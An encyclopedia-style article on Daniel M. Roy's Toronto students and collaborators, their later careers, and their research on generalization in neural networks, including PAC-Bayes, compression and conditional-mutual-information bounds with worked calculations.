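# Daniel M. Roy's students and collaborators and their research on generalization in machine learning

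## Who trained with Roy and where they went

Daniel M. Roy is a statistician and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, where he is a professor working on the mathematical foundations of machine learning. He took all his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finishing a doctorate under Leslie Kaelbling in 2011. He then held research fellowships in Zoubin Ghahramani's machine learning group at the University of Cambridge before moving to Toronto. The University of Toronto's profile *Daniel Roy* lists learning theory, online learning, the statistics of networks, probabilistic programming and the foundations of statistics among his interests. He was one of the founding faculty of the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research, whose page *Daniel Roy* credits him with pioneering work on "empirically grounded statistical theory for deep learning". That theory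 aims to explain why a network large enough to memorize its training data can still do well on new data.

### The problem of generalization

A learning algorithm fits a model to a finite set of examples, but its user wants the model to work on new ones. Let R be the probability that the model mislabels a new example from the same source, and let r be the share of the n training examples that it mislabels. The generalization gap is R − r. Suppose a network labels all 50,000 of its training photographs correctly but mislabels 800 of 10,000 photographs it was not trained on. Its training error r is 0%, its error on new data R is about 8%, and the gap is about 8 percentage points.

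A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on R or on the gap. If a theorem proves that this network's error is at most 20%, the bound is loose but nonvacuous, because it rules out higher error rates. A bound of 140% is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Textbook bounds are vacuous for most neural networks, and a short calculation shows why. If training can produce any one of M different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the gap for every one of those models is at most

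√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to roughly 1,500%. Even a tiny network with just over 4,500 weights has a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out.

A network's size, however it is measured, cannot by itself explain why the network generalizes. A large network will learn to reproduce every label in its training set even when the labels are random, but it then does no better than guessing on new data. The same architecture and training method generalize when the labels are correct. An explanation therefore has to consider the data, or the weights that training produces, as well as the network's capacity. Much of the work by Roy and his collaborators replaces the count of possible models with a measure of how much the trained model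 depends on its training examples.

### The Toronto group

Roy lists twenty former members of his group: nine doctoral students, five postdocs, three master's students and three undergraduates. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Daniel Murphy Roy* includes all of these doctorates except Ekansh Sharma's, from Victor Veitch's in 2017 to three in 2023. The table covers the six former doctoral students whose work is most relevant to what follows.

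| Name | Role and field | Thesis subject | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor Veitch | PhD 2017, statistics | Random graphs with few edges | Columbia; Google, from 2020; University of Chicago, from 2021 |
| Jeffrey Negrea | PhD 2022, statistics | Markov chains and approximate inference | University of Chicago, 2022–23; University of Waterloo, from July 2023 |
| Mahdi Haghifam | PhD 2023, electrical and computer engineering | Information-theoretic measures of generalization | Northeastern University; Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) |
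| Blair Bilodeau | PhD 2023, statistics | Minimax theory (the best guarantee available in the worst case) | Voleon Group, from 2023 |
| Mufan Li | PhD 2023, statistics | Doctoral papers with Roy on very deep, very wide networks | Princeton; University of Waterloo, from July 2025 |
| Ekansh Sharma | PhD expected 2025, computer science | Straight-line paths between trained networks | Google |

Only Haghifam's thesis has generalization in its title, but others among the six also worked on it. In a 2023 University of Waterloo interview, *Dr. Jeffrey Negrea Joins Statistics and Actuarial Science as Assistant Professor*, Negrea said that Veitch, then a senior student, had invited him to Roy's weekly meetings and mentioned the free food. He said most of the research with Roy was joint, often with two doctoral students working on one problem, and singled out Haghifam and Bilodeau as collaborators.

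The publications fit that account. Negrea wrote papers on generalization with Haghifam and shared first authorship with Bilodeau on a paper about prediction when the data do not come from one fixed random source. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Jeffrey Negrea* lists a thesis on a third subject, Markov chains, with Jeffrey Rosenthal as second adviser, so the thesis title does not reflect Negrea's work on generalization.

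Veitch's thesis is about the statistics of modelling graphs (networks of people or objects), not generalization. In the standard model, each vertex has a random hidden type, and each pair of vertices is joined with a probability that depends on their types. Such a graph is exchangeable, which means that relabelling the vertices does not change the probabilities. But the number of edges then grows with the square of the number of vertices, so doubling the membership of a social network would double the average member's number of friends. Real networks do not behave like that.

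In Veitch's models, the vertices are scattered along an unbounded line and have types from an unbounded range. The symmetry here is that swapping equal stretches of the line doesn't change the probabilities. If the line is cut off at length t and only vertices with at least one edge are kept, the number of edges grows like t², but the number of vertices can grow faster than t. The share of pairs that are joined can therefore fall towards zero as the graph grows. These models include every exchangeable graph model as a special case.

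Veitch's thesis won the Statistical Society of Canada's Pierre Robillard Award for the best thesis in probability or statistics defended at a Canadian university. The award citation, *Victor Veitch* (Roy, 2018), calls its contributions "foundational", but Roy was the citation's main author, so this is largely an adviser's judgment. Random graphs remained a shared subject for some years. Sharma's 2018 master's thesis studied a two-sided version of these sparse graphs, and Sharma, Veitch, Roy and the postdoc Zacharie Naulet later published estimators for them.

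In April 2020 Veitch announced that he would work at Google until January 2021, when he would become an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. The university's page *Victor Veitch*, last updated in July 2023, lists him at both, and in 2026 he still gave his affiliations as Chicago and Google DeepMind. Negrea spent a year as a postdoc at Chicago's Data Science Institute and started at Waterloo on 1 July 2023.

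Haghifam went to Northeastern to work with Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, and is now a research assistant professor, according to TTIC's *Dr. Mahdi Haghifam*. Li, whose other adviser was Murat Erdogdu, worked with Boris Hanin at Princeton and expected to join the University of Waterloo in July 2025. Waterloo's *Mufan Li* confirms the appointment.

Bilodeau is the only person in the table who left for finance. Bilodeau interned at Google Brain in 2022, finished the doctorate in 2023, declined a Canadian government postdoctoral fellowship and joined Voleon, an investment firm that builds its strategies with statistical learning. By April 2025 Bilodeau was a senior member of its research staff.

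Sharma's move to Google is less well documented, and the evidence for it comes from Roy's list. In 2025 Sharma was still a final-year student looking for a research job in industry.

### Gintare Karolina Dziugaite

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Roy's most frequent collaborator in this research, took her doctorate at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, in whose group Roy had been a fellow. She was never a Toronto student, and Roy lists her among his coauthors rather than his alumni. Their first joint paper, with Ghahramani in 2015, was about training networks that generate data. By 2018 they had published three more, all on PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of generalization bounds for models with some randomness in their weights. Her thesis, *Revisiting generalization for deep learning* (Dziugaite, 2019), has PAC-Bayes, flat minima and generative models in its subtitle, so it covers mostly the same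 topics as her papers with Roy.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite later led the Trustworthy AI program at Element AI, a Canadian company that ServiceNow bought. A 2023 biography for ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists her at Google Brain in Toronto. Google merged Brain into DeepMind that year. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where she is an associate member, lists her on its website as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and an adjunct professor at McGill University.

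Roy lists about 25 papers and preprints with Dziugaite between 2015 and 2025. Of the six former students in the table, Negrea, Haghifam and Sharma are coauthors on some of these, while Veitch, Bilodeau and Li are on none. Dziugaite was closer to a second senior colleague for the three who wrote with her, and should not be counted as a trainee of the Toronto group.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Michael Carbin trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. When they copied larger image networks at the very start of training, the error rose sharply in the middle of the line. When they copied them a little way into training, the rise disappeared, which suggests that the broad outcome of training settles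 early.

Sharma studied the harder case of networks that start from different random weights. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their neurons shuffled, and a straight line between their weights then passes through networks that perform poorly. Sharma, Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that a single reshuffling could align two networks at matching stages throughout their training, not only at the end. Sharma wrote a doctoral thesis on such straight-line paths between networks. Sharma also co-wrote a 2025 paper, without Roy or Dziugaite, that uses the same symmetry to move a sparse pattern of connections from one network to another with different starting weights.

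### Other members and other subjects

Most of the remaining alumni work at universities. Jun Yang, whom Roy and Rosenthal co-advised, finished in 2020, held a fellowship at Oxford until 2023 and then became an assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen. Yanbo Tang finished in 2022 and went to Imperial College London, first as a fellow and then as a lecturer. Among the postdocs, Ali Ramezani-Kebrya, who worked with Roy on reducing the communication needed to train models across many machines, is an associate professor in Oslo, and Naulet became an assistant professor at Université Paris-Sud. The later posts of Tang and these two postdocs come from Roy's own list, which he last revised after December 2025.

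Duanmu is a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, and *Haosui Duanmu* lists Roy as one of three doctoral advisers. The logician David Schrittesser, a former research associate at Toronto, is also a professor at Harbin, according to Schrittesser's page, *David Schrittesser*. With Roy, they applied nonstandard analysis, a branch of logic that makes infinitely small numbers rigorous, to an old problem in statistics. Statisticians call a decision procedure admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. They call it Bayes if it is the best choice under some prior, a probability distribution over those states. The two ideas nearly coincide, but some admissible procedures are not Bayes under any ordinary prior. The three showed that the match becomes exact, in a suitable sense, if priors can give a state an infinitely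 small probability.

Roy's group also continued to work on probabilistic programming, the subject of his doctorate. Probabilistic programming represents a probability distribution as a program that generates random samples from it. A user can fix some of the program's variables to observed values and infer the likely values of the others. Roy helped define Church, an early probabilistic programming language. With Nathanael Ackerman and Cameron Freer, he also proved a limit on the whole approach by showing that no algorithm can compute the conditional probabilities of some distributions that a computer can sample from. Sharma worked with him on the approximations that practical systems use instead. These projects are not about generalization in neural networks, but they may have influenced a former student's later interest in causality, logic or decision-making as much as the better-known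 bounds did.

Roy has said that he is not currently taking new students or postdocs. He stepped down as the Vector Institute's research director on 31 December 2025 to become a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in London, and he is on leave from the University of Toronto.

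## Computing error bounds and testing them against experiments

The formula for M possible models gives useless error bounds for a network because it counts every setting the weights could have taken. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on the KL divergence between two probability distributions over the weights: a prior, fixed before anyone looks at the training examples, and a posterior, chosen afterwards. The divergence is large and the bound is poor if training has to find very precise weights, but the divergence can be small even for an enormous network if a broad range of weights would have done nearly as well.

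John Langford and Rich Caruana applied this idea in 2001 to networks with two hidden units. They changed each weight separately to see how far it could move before the training error rose noticeably. In a large network, changing one weight often has almost no effect, so the test reveals little about how much large groups of weights matter. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, replaced this test with an optimization over all the weights at once. To their knowledge, the results were the first nonvacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

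### The 2017 method

The task was a simplified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was in the range 0–4 or 5–9. The method has five steps:

1. Start from random weights w₀ and train an ordinary network by SGD until it makes almost no errors on the training images.
2. Surround the trained weights w with a Gaussian distribution Q, the posterior. Each weight now has a mean and a variance s, and the network draws fresh weights from Q whenever it classifies an image.
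3. Take as the prior P another Gaussian, centred on w₀, with the same variance λ for every weight.
4. Adjust the means and variances by gradient descent to minimize the training error of Q (or rather a smooth stand-in for it) plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from P.
5. Put the final Q into the PAC-Bayes theorem and compute the guarantee.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

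kl(r(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. r(Q) is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R(Q) is their average error on new data, the unknown quantity. KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The small kl on the left is the same measure applied to two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability r and one with probability R:

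kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

It is zero when r = R and grows as they move apart, so an upper limit on it gives an upper limit on R.

Because the theorem holds for every Q simultaneously, the user may choose Q after seeing the data, but P must not depend on the data. Random starting weights don't, and centring P on them gave much better bounds than centring it on zero, because the random start fixes one of the many equivalent orderings of the neurons in each layer. The user can also choose λ from a fixed grid after seeing the data, which adds a small term to the bound.

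The widening in step 4 matters because of what each weight adds to the KL divergence:

½ [s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ].

A weight that stays at its starting value and keeps the prior's variance adds nothing to the KL divergence from the prior. If its variance must instead be one hundredth of the prior's, it adds about 1.8. Doing this for 471,000 weights would add about 850,000, or more than 15 per training image, and the resulting bound would rule out almost no error rates. The optimizer therefore widens the distribution wherever this doesn't raise the training error too much.

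### The 600-unit example

The smallest KL divergence in the experiment came from a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, trained on 55,000 images. After the optimization, the divergence was 5,144 and the randomized network's training error was 0.028. The logarithmic terms add less than 1% to the divergence, so the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality is about 5,170 / 54,999, or 0.094.

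The last step is to find the largest R for which kl(0.028‖R) is at most 0.094. Trying R = 0.161 gives 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.839), which is −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094. The bound is therefore 16.1%. A simpler version of the theorem limits R to r + √(0.094/2), which gives about 24.5%. Both versions use the same information, but the square-root version is loose when the training error is close to zero.

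Dziugaite and Roy repeated the calculation for other networks and for one trained on random labels. All errors below are for the randomized networks.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
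| One of 600 units, random labels | as in the first row | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

The random-label result is the best evidence that the method measures something relevant. The architecture is the same as in the first row, but memorizing random labels requires setting the weights much more precisely, and the divergence is 39 times as large. The square-root term alone is 1.352, already above 1 before adding any training error, so the bound is vacuous. It should be, because no valid bound could guarantee good performance on random labels.

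The bounds for real labels are still loose, at five to six times the measured test error, and they rise with the size of the network although the test error hardly changes. Testing the network on images held back from training gives a tighter upper limit on the error rate, about 3%, but does not explain why the network works. The competing explanations in 2017 relied on the size of the weights, but when Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound based on weight size for a similar network, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

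The guarantee also covers only the randomized network, not the one SGD produced. The SGD network had a lower measured test error, 0.018, but the theorem bounds the average error over Q, and a single network from Q could do worse. The SGD weights were closer to the centre of Q than a typical random draw, which makes a large difference in performance unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Dziugaite and Roy left open the problem of extending the guarantee to a fixed network.

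### Compression and ImageNet

The next large step was *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018), by which time Victor Veitch had moved to Columbia. The paper used a different prior, one that favours networks with short descriptions. Under a fixed code for writing networks as strings of bits, a network whose string has length L gets a prior probability of roughly 2 to the power of −L. If the posterior puts all its probability on one network, its KL divergence from this prior is about L × ln 2. A network that compresses into a small file therefore gets a good bound, and ordinary compression software can produce the file.

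Trained networks tolerate some noise in their weights, so part of the compressed file records precision that the network doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues then put Gaussian noise on the remaining weights and subtracted the unneeded bits. They say they borrowed the randomized network from Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 paper as a convenient way to express this tolerance.

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The team took MobileNet, a network designed for phones, removed 67% of its weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values. This cut the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB, and allowing for noise reduced the effective size to 350 KiB. With 95% confidence, the randomized network's error was below 96.5% for its top prediction and below 89% for its top five predictions.

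The 96.5% error limit is below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among 1,000 categories, so it proves that the network learned something general, but little more. The network's first guess was right on 65% of the training images, an error rate of 35%. The bound is much higher because an effective size of 350 KiB corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.6 per training image, against 0.094 in the MNIST example. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp bound would require a file of about 30 KiB.

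Unlike the 2017 method, theirs does not require retraining the network to improve its bound. They also proved the converse, that if a learning method overfits, the networks it produces must, on average, be hard to compress. In their experiments, networks trained on more heavily randomized labels lost accuracy sooner as compression increased.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

Other groups produced the recent bounds for language models. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had extended compression bounds to the pretraining of language models by 2024, and two teams that include neither Roy nor Dziugaite adapted that approach to fine-tuning in 2026. Both teams measure the complexity of only the change that fine-tuning makes to an existing model, which can be tiny even when the model has billions of weights.

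Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The theorem applies only to a fixed rule, but a language model chooses its words partly at random. They therefore generated the random numbers separately and treated them as part of the input, which makes the model's answer a fixed function of the question and the numbers.

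Zhu and colleagues' training procedure relies on the fact that a PAC-Bayes bound holds regardless of how the final model was found. A "teacher" version of the model, Qwen3.5-4B, first learns the tasks with a fairly large set of adjustable weights. A "student" then learns to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. In four subject areas, the accuracy guaranteed for the student was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's own. The guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average when the student learned directly from rewards instead of from a teacher.

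Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed bounds for models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They are also separate from Roy's group, although Rudner is at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Their paper cites the 2017 paper as a precedent, but its compression technique comes more directly from Lotfi's work, which Rudner coauthored.

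Most of the improvement came from letting fine-tuning adjust very few numbers. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled examples, LoRA, the usual method for fine-tuning with less computation, gave vacuous bounds because its changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. With a far more compact method, the changes to one eight-billion-weight judge took 64 bits, plus 512 for the scaling factors needed to decode them. Sharing one scaling factor across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80, which matters mainly when examples are scarce. The error bounds for five judges on BeaverTails were between 0.169 and 0.226, but the judges' test errors were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with LoRA.

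These bounds are much tighter than the one for ImageNet, but they show only that a small adjustment to a capable model generalizes, not why the original model is capable. They also hold only for new examples from the same source as the training data. Lamb and colleagues note that the base model also must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, which is hard to check when the examples are public and the base model was trained on much of the internet.

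Dziugaite and Roy returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*. A compression bound can show that a particular trained network is simple, but not why a simple solution existed. The paper attributes the existence of a simple solution to the data. Suppose a small, unknown "teacher" network would have low error on the task. The chance that a much larger random network behaves like that teacher depends mainly on the teacher's size. If a learner draws large networks at random in a way that favours low training error, the number of examples it needs also depends on the teacher's size, not on the size of the networks it draws.

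This leads to defining a dataset's complexity as the size of the smallest teacher that reaches a given excess error. Dziugaite and Roy estimated the complexity of standard datasets by comparing the rates implied by their bounds with the rates at which error falls in published experiments. The result applies to an idealized random sampler, so applying it to SGD would require a further argument.

### The dispute over uniform convergence

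Most generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence. These bounds come from proving that training error and true error are close for every model in some class at once, which includes the trained model. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) doubted that any such argument could fully explain why large networks generalize.

They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST with SGD, one image at a time, and computed two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights. A bound should shrink as the training set grows, because the error does. Each doubling of the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%, because the weights moved further from their starting point. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the size of the effect depends on the training settings.

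Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed learning problems in which uniform convergence provably fails. The usual remedy for a poor bound is to exclude models that the training method would never produce. They excluded all such models, and every model that remained had a true error below some small ε, yet the best uniform bound was still at least 1 − ε. They extended the result to PAC-Bayes bounds for fixed networks in these problems, but acknowledged that uniform convergence might still work when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

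Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied the same year with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. Their simplest example shows both the problem and their answer. Each input is a string of 40 bits, labeled 1 if at most half of the bits are ones and 0 otherwise. A learning method trained on 1,000 random strings labels every string correctly except the mirror image of each training string, which is made by flipping every bit. There are about a trillion strings, so the method's true error is below one in a billion.

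The 1,000 mirror images were just as likely to have been the training set. The model learned from them would have a true error of almost zero, but it would be wrong on all 1,000 of the actual training strings, a training error of 100%. Any class broad enough to contain the models this method typically produces must contain such a model, so no useful limit on the difference between the two errors can hold for the whole class.

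The reply is to analyse a stand-in for the learned model, which the three call a surrogate. If h is the learned model and Q is the surrogate, the average generalization gap of h splits exactly into three parts:

R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)].

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. In the example, the surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits. Its average true error is the same as the original's and its training error is slightly higher, but its mistakes are no longer tied to particular mirror images. If it replaces 20 of the 40 bits, the bound on the original model's gap is below 1%.

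Negrea and colleagues also applied the idea to linear regression with more variables than examples, where a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Their surrogate is the model the same method would have learned from labels without noise. In the first version of the paper, they claimed a result under slightly weaker conditions than those in earlier work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the same conditions as the earlier work and essentially matches its bound.

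The reply proves again that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to the learned model, so the objection stands, but it also shows that uniform convergence can still be used for part of the analysis. The weak point is the choice of surrogate. If the surrogate discards all information about the training data, or none of it, the equation is true but useless, and the two successful surrogates depend on knowing how the problem was built. Nobody in this exchange produced a surrogate for a realistic deep network.

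The two sides' positions were fairly close by 2021. In a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) thanked Roy, Dziugaite and Negrea for discussions and named modified forms of uniform convergence as one way forward. The thesis turned to a more empirical method, which estimates a network's error from how often two separately trained copies disagree on unlabelled data.

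### Testing measures in their worst case

A bound can be numerically vacuous and still be informative if it rises and falls with the true error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had tested many generalization measures for this property across many networks and averaged the results. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, including Roy, objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020).

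Suppose there are ten experimental settings, such as "increase the depth from two layers to three", each with 100 pairs of networks, and a measure is used to predict which network in each pair generalizes better. Measure A is right for every pair in nine settings and wrong for every pair in the tenth. Measure B is wrong for 20 of the 100 pairs in every setting. A has a lower average error than B (10% versus 20%), but the average doesn't show that A is less accurate than random guessing in the tenth setting.

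Dziugaite and colleagues therefore scored each measure by how it did in its worst setting. They trained thousands of networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and compared pairs that differed in only one respect: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples or dataset. They discarded settings where the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from chance, which left more than 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures. Each measure was wrong every time in at least one setting.

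Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some based on the size of the weights moved in the wrong direction, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. This supports Nagarajan and Kolter's finding with a different experiment. Most measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth. A few derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did better, including one that measures how much noise the weights tolerate, the same property that the 2017 method uses. That measure did well when the depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Width was hard to study because it barely affected generalization. Only 328 of 4,000 settings remained after filtering out differences that could be due to chance.

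The worst-case score is severe because one bad setting gives a measure a bad score, however well it does elsewhere. The score also depends on which settings the experimenters include. These networks were trained without dropout, a common technique for limiting overfitting that most of Jiang's networks used. The smaller ones overfitted badly on CIFAR-10, where almost all of the noise-tolerance measure's failures with depth occurred. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings.

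## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

From 2019, Roy, Dziugaite, Negrea, Haghifam and Ashish Khisti of the University of Toronto studied how much information about the training examples ends up in the weights. This quantity differs from the measures in the experiments above, which describe a single finished network. If the weights contain nothing specific to the training examples, the model's error on them is a fair estimate of its error on new data.

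The first bounds of this kind used mutual information. Let S be the set of n training examples, W the trained weights and I(W;S) the mutual information between them. For losses between 0 and 1, work by Russo and Zou and by Xu and Raginsky showed that

expected gap ≤ √(I(W;S) / 2n).

"Expected" means averaged over all possible training sets, so, unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this bound does not cover one particular trained model. A bigger problem is that I(W;S) can be infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a method that outputs the exact average of its data can reveal infinite information and still generalize well.

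### Known pairs and hidden coin flips

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this problem by counting at most one bit per example. They defined CMI through a thought experiment:

1. Draw 2n examples from the same source and arrange them in n pairs.
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set.
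3. Train the model on the n chosen examples.
4. Show an observer the model and all the pairs, but not the coin flips.

CMI is the mutual information between the model and the coin flips, given the pairs. It is zero if the model reveals nothing about the flips, and it reaches its maximum of n ln 2 nats (about 0.69n nats, or n bits) if the model reveals all of them. The unused examples exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them.

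A simple guessing strategy shows why a low CMI forces a small gap. Suppose a classifier's error is 10 percentage points higher on new data than on its training data. If the model labels only one example in a pair correctly, the observer guesses that it was trained on that example. Otherwise, the observer guesses at random. This strategy picks the training example in 55% of pairs, which requires about 0.005 nats of information per coin, or about 50 nats for 10,000 coins. A model with a CMI well below 50 nats therefore can't have a gap that large.

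The general bound, for losses between 0 and 1, is

expected gap ≤ √(2 · CMI / n).

With n = 10,000 and a CMI of 50 nats, the bound is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. A model has that CMI if an observer can identify about 72 of its training examples with certainty and learns nothing about the others. If the observer can identify all 10,000, the CMI is 6,931 nats and the bound is about 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound is below 1 only when CMI is less than n/2.

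In *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues proved that CMI never exceeds I(W;S). I(W;S) is the sum of what the weights reveal about the pairs and what they reveal about the coins, and CMI is only the second part. They also pointed out that the observer's task is a form of membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was used for training. A low CMI limits how well any such attacker can reconstruct the training set.

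### Training with added noise

Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for a real network, because they depend on the unknown distribution the data come from. The Toronto papers estimated upper bounds on them for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of SGD that adds Gaussian noise at every step. Pensia, Jog and Loh had shown in 2018 that the information in the final weights is at most the sum of contributions from the individual steps. A step contributes little if the noise is large compared with the influence of the data. But they bounded that influence by the steepest slope the loss could have anywhere, which is very large for a deep network.

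In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) replaced the steepest slope of the loss with the error in predicting each training step. They hold out one training example at random and build a prior that predicts each step from the remaining examples. The prior may use those examples because the resulting bound concerns only the error on the held-out one. Averaging over the choice of held-out example extends the bound to the whole training set.

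Suppose training uses batches of 100 from a set of 50,000, so the held-out example appears in about one batch in 500. For every other batch, the prior has access to all the data, so it predicts the step exactly, apart from the noise, and the step adds nothing to the bound. When the held-out example does appear, the prior replaces that example's gradient (the change it calls for in the weights) with the average gradient of the examples available to it, and only the difference between the two gradients adds to the bound. In the experiments, the squared differences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradients used in a comparable earlier bound.

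The 2020 paper combined this forecast with CMI. The prior is given both members of the held-out pair but not the coin flip, so its first prediction is a blend of their two gradients. Each training step provides some evidence about which example is in use, and the prior shifts its weight toward the more likely one. Once the evidence identifies the example, the forecasts become exact and the bound stops growing, because information that has already leaked isn't counted again.

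Haghifam and colleagues tested the new bound on networks trained with noise, using the full dataset at each step. The table shows the measured gap and three bounds on it at the end of training. The earliest bound is by Jian Li, Luo and Qiao, who were not part of the Toronto group.

| Data and network | Measured gap | Li, Luo and Qiao | Negrea and colleagues | Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
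| MNIST, fully connected | 0.88% | 600% | 68% | 45% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.55% | 245% | 21% | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3.7% | 599% | 83% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 33% | 20,754% | 4,113% | 72% |

The biggest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where the network overfitted badly. The overfitting made the held-out example easy to identify, and the bound levelled off after about 600 steps. Adding the 9% training error to the bound gives an upper limit of about 81% on the network's error, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten classes. On MNIST the bounds are 30 to 50 times the measured gap. The convolutional MNIST network generalized so well that the prior barely distinguished the two candidates, and the new method improved little on the old one.

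These results also depend on the added noise, which ordinary SGD doesn't have. In 2021 Gergely Neu, Dziugaite, Haghifam and Roy obtained a bound for SGD by comparing it with an imaginary noisy copy, but for convex problems the bound was weaker than the best one known.

### Where the method fails

The group studied stochastic convex optimization (SCO) to find out whether better analysis could close that gap. In these problems the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and theorists know the best achievable error. With suitable settings, gradient descent on n examples has a generalization gap of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of parameters.

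In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) constructed an SCO problem in which gradient descent achieves this gap but has CMI of order n. The CMI bound therefore does not approach zero as the amount of training data grows.

Each example in the construction is a long string of random bits, and the model has one weight per bit. With ten training examples, each string has 153,600 bits, and about 150 positions will be 0 in all ten strings by chance. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by a small, recognizable amount, so an observer can identify the positions from the trained model. Every training example has a 0 at all of them, while an unused example almost certainly does not. The observer can therefore recover practically every coin flip that selected the training examples.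 The changes to the weights are too small to affect the loss much, so the model still generalizes.

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights doesn't help. Noise strong enough to make the marks unreadable also changes the loss too much, because it is spread over so many weights. PAC-Bayes bounds that rely on this kind of noise fail on the same example. The paper concludes that its results cast doubt on the technique for deep learning too, but it doesn't prove that the technique fails there. The construction needs exponentially more parameters than examples. It also assumes equal noise on every weight, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 method chose a separate variance for each, and the bounds they computed for real networks still hold.

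*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), by Attias, Dziugaite, Haghifam, Roi Livni and Roy, shows that no other algorithm can, in general, learn as well as gradient descent while revealing less about its training data. It proves that for some SCO problems, every learner that reaches excess error ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some data distribution. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. Both rates are the best possible. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

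In the hard problem for the general case, each example is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and the learner has to find a direction that agrees with the average of the whole population. One such learner averages 10,000 examples and rescales the result to length 1. In a billion dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular. If the population has almost no common direction, each training example has an inner product of about 0.01 with the learner's output, while a new example typically has one of about 0.00003. Anyone who has the output can easily tell training examples from new ones. The theorem shows that every accurate learner leaves such traces, whatever method it uses.

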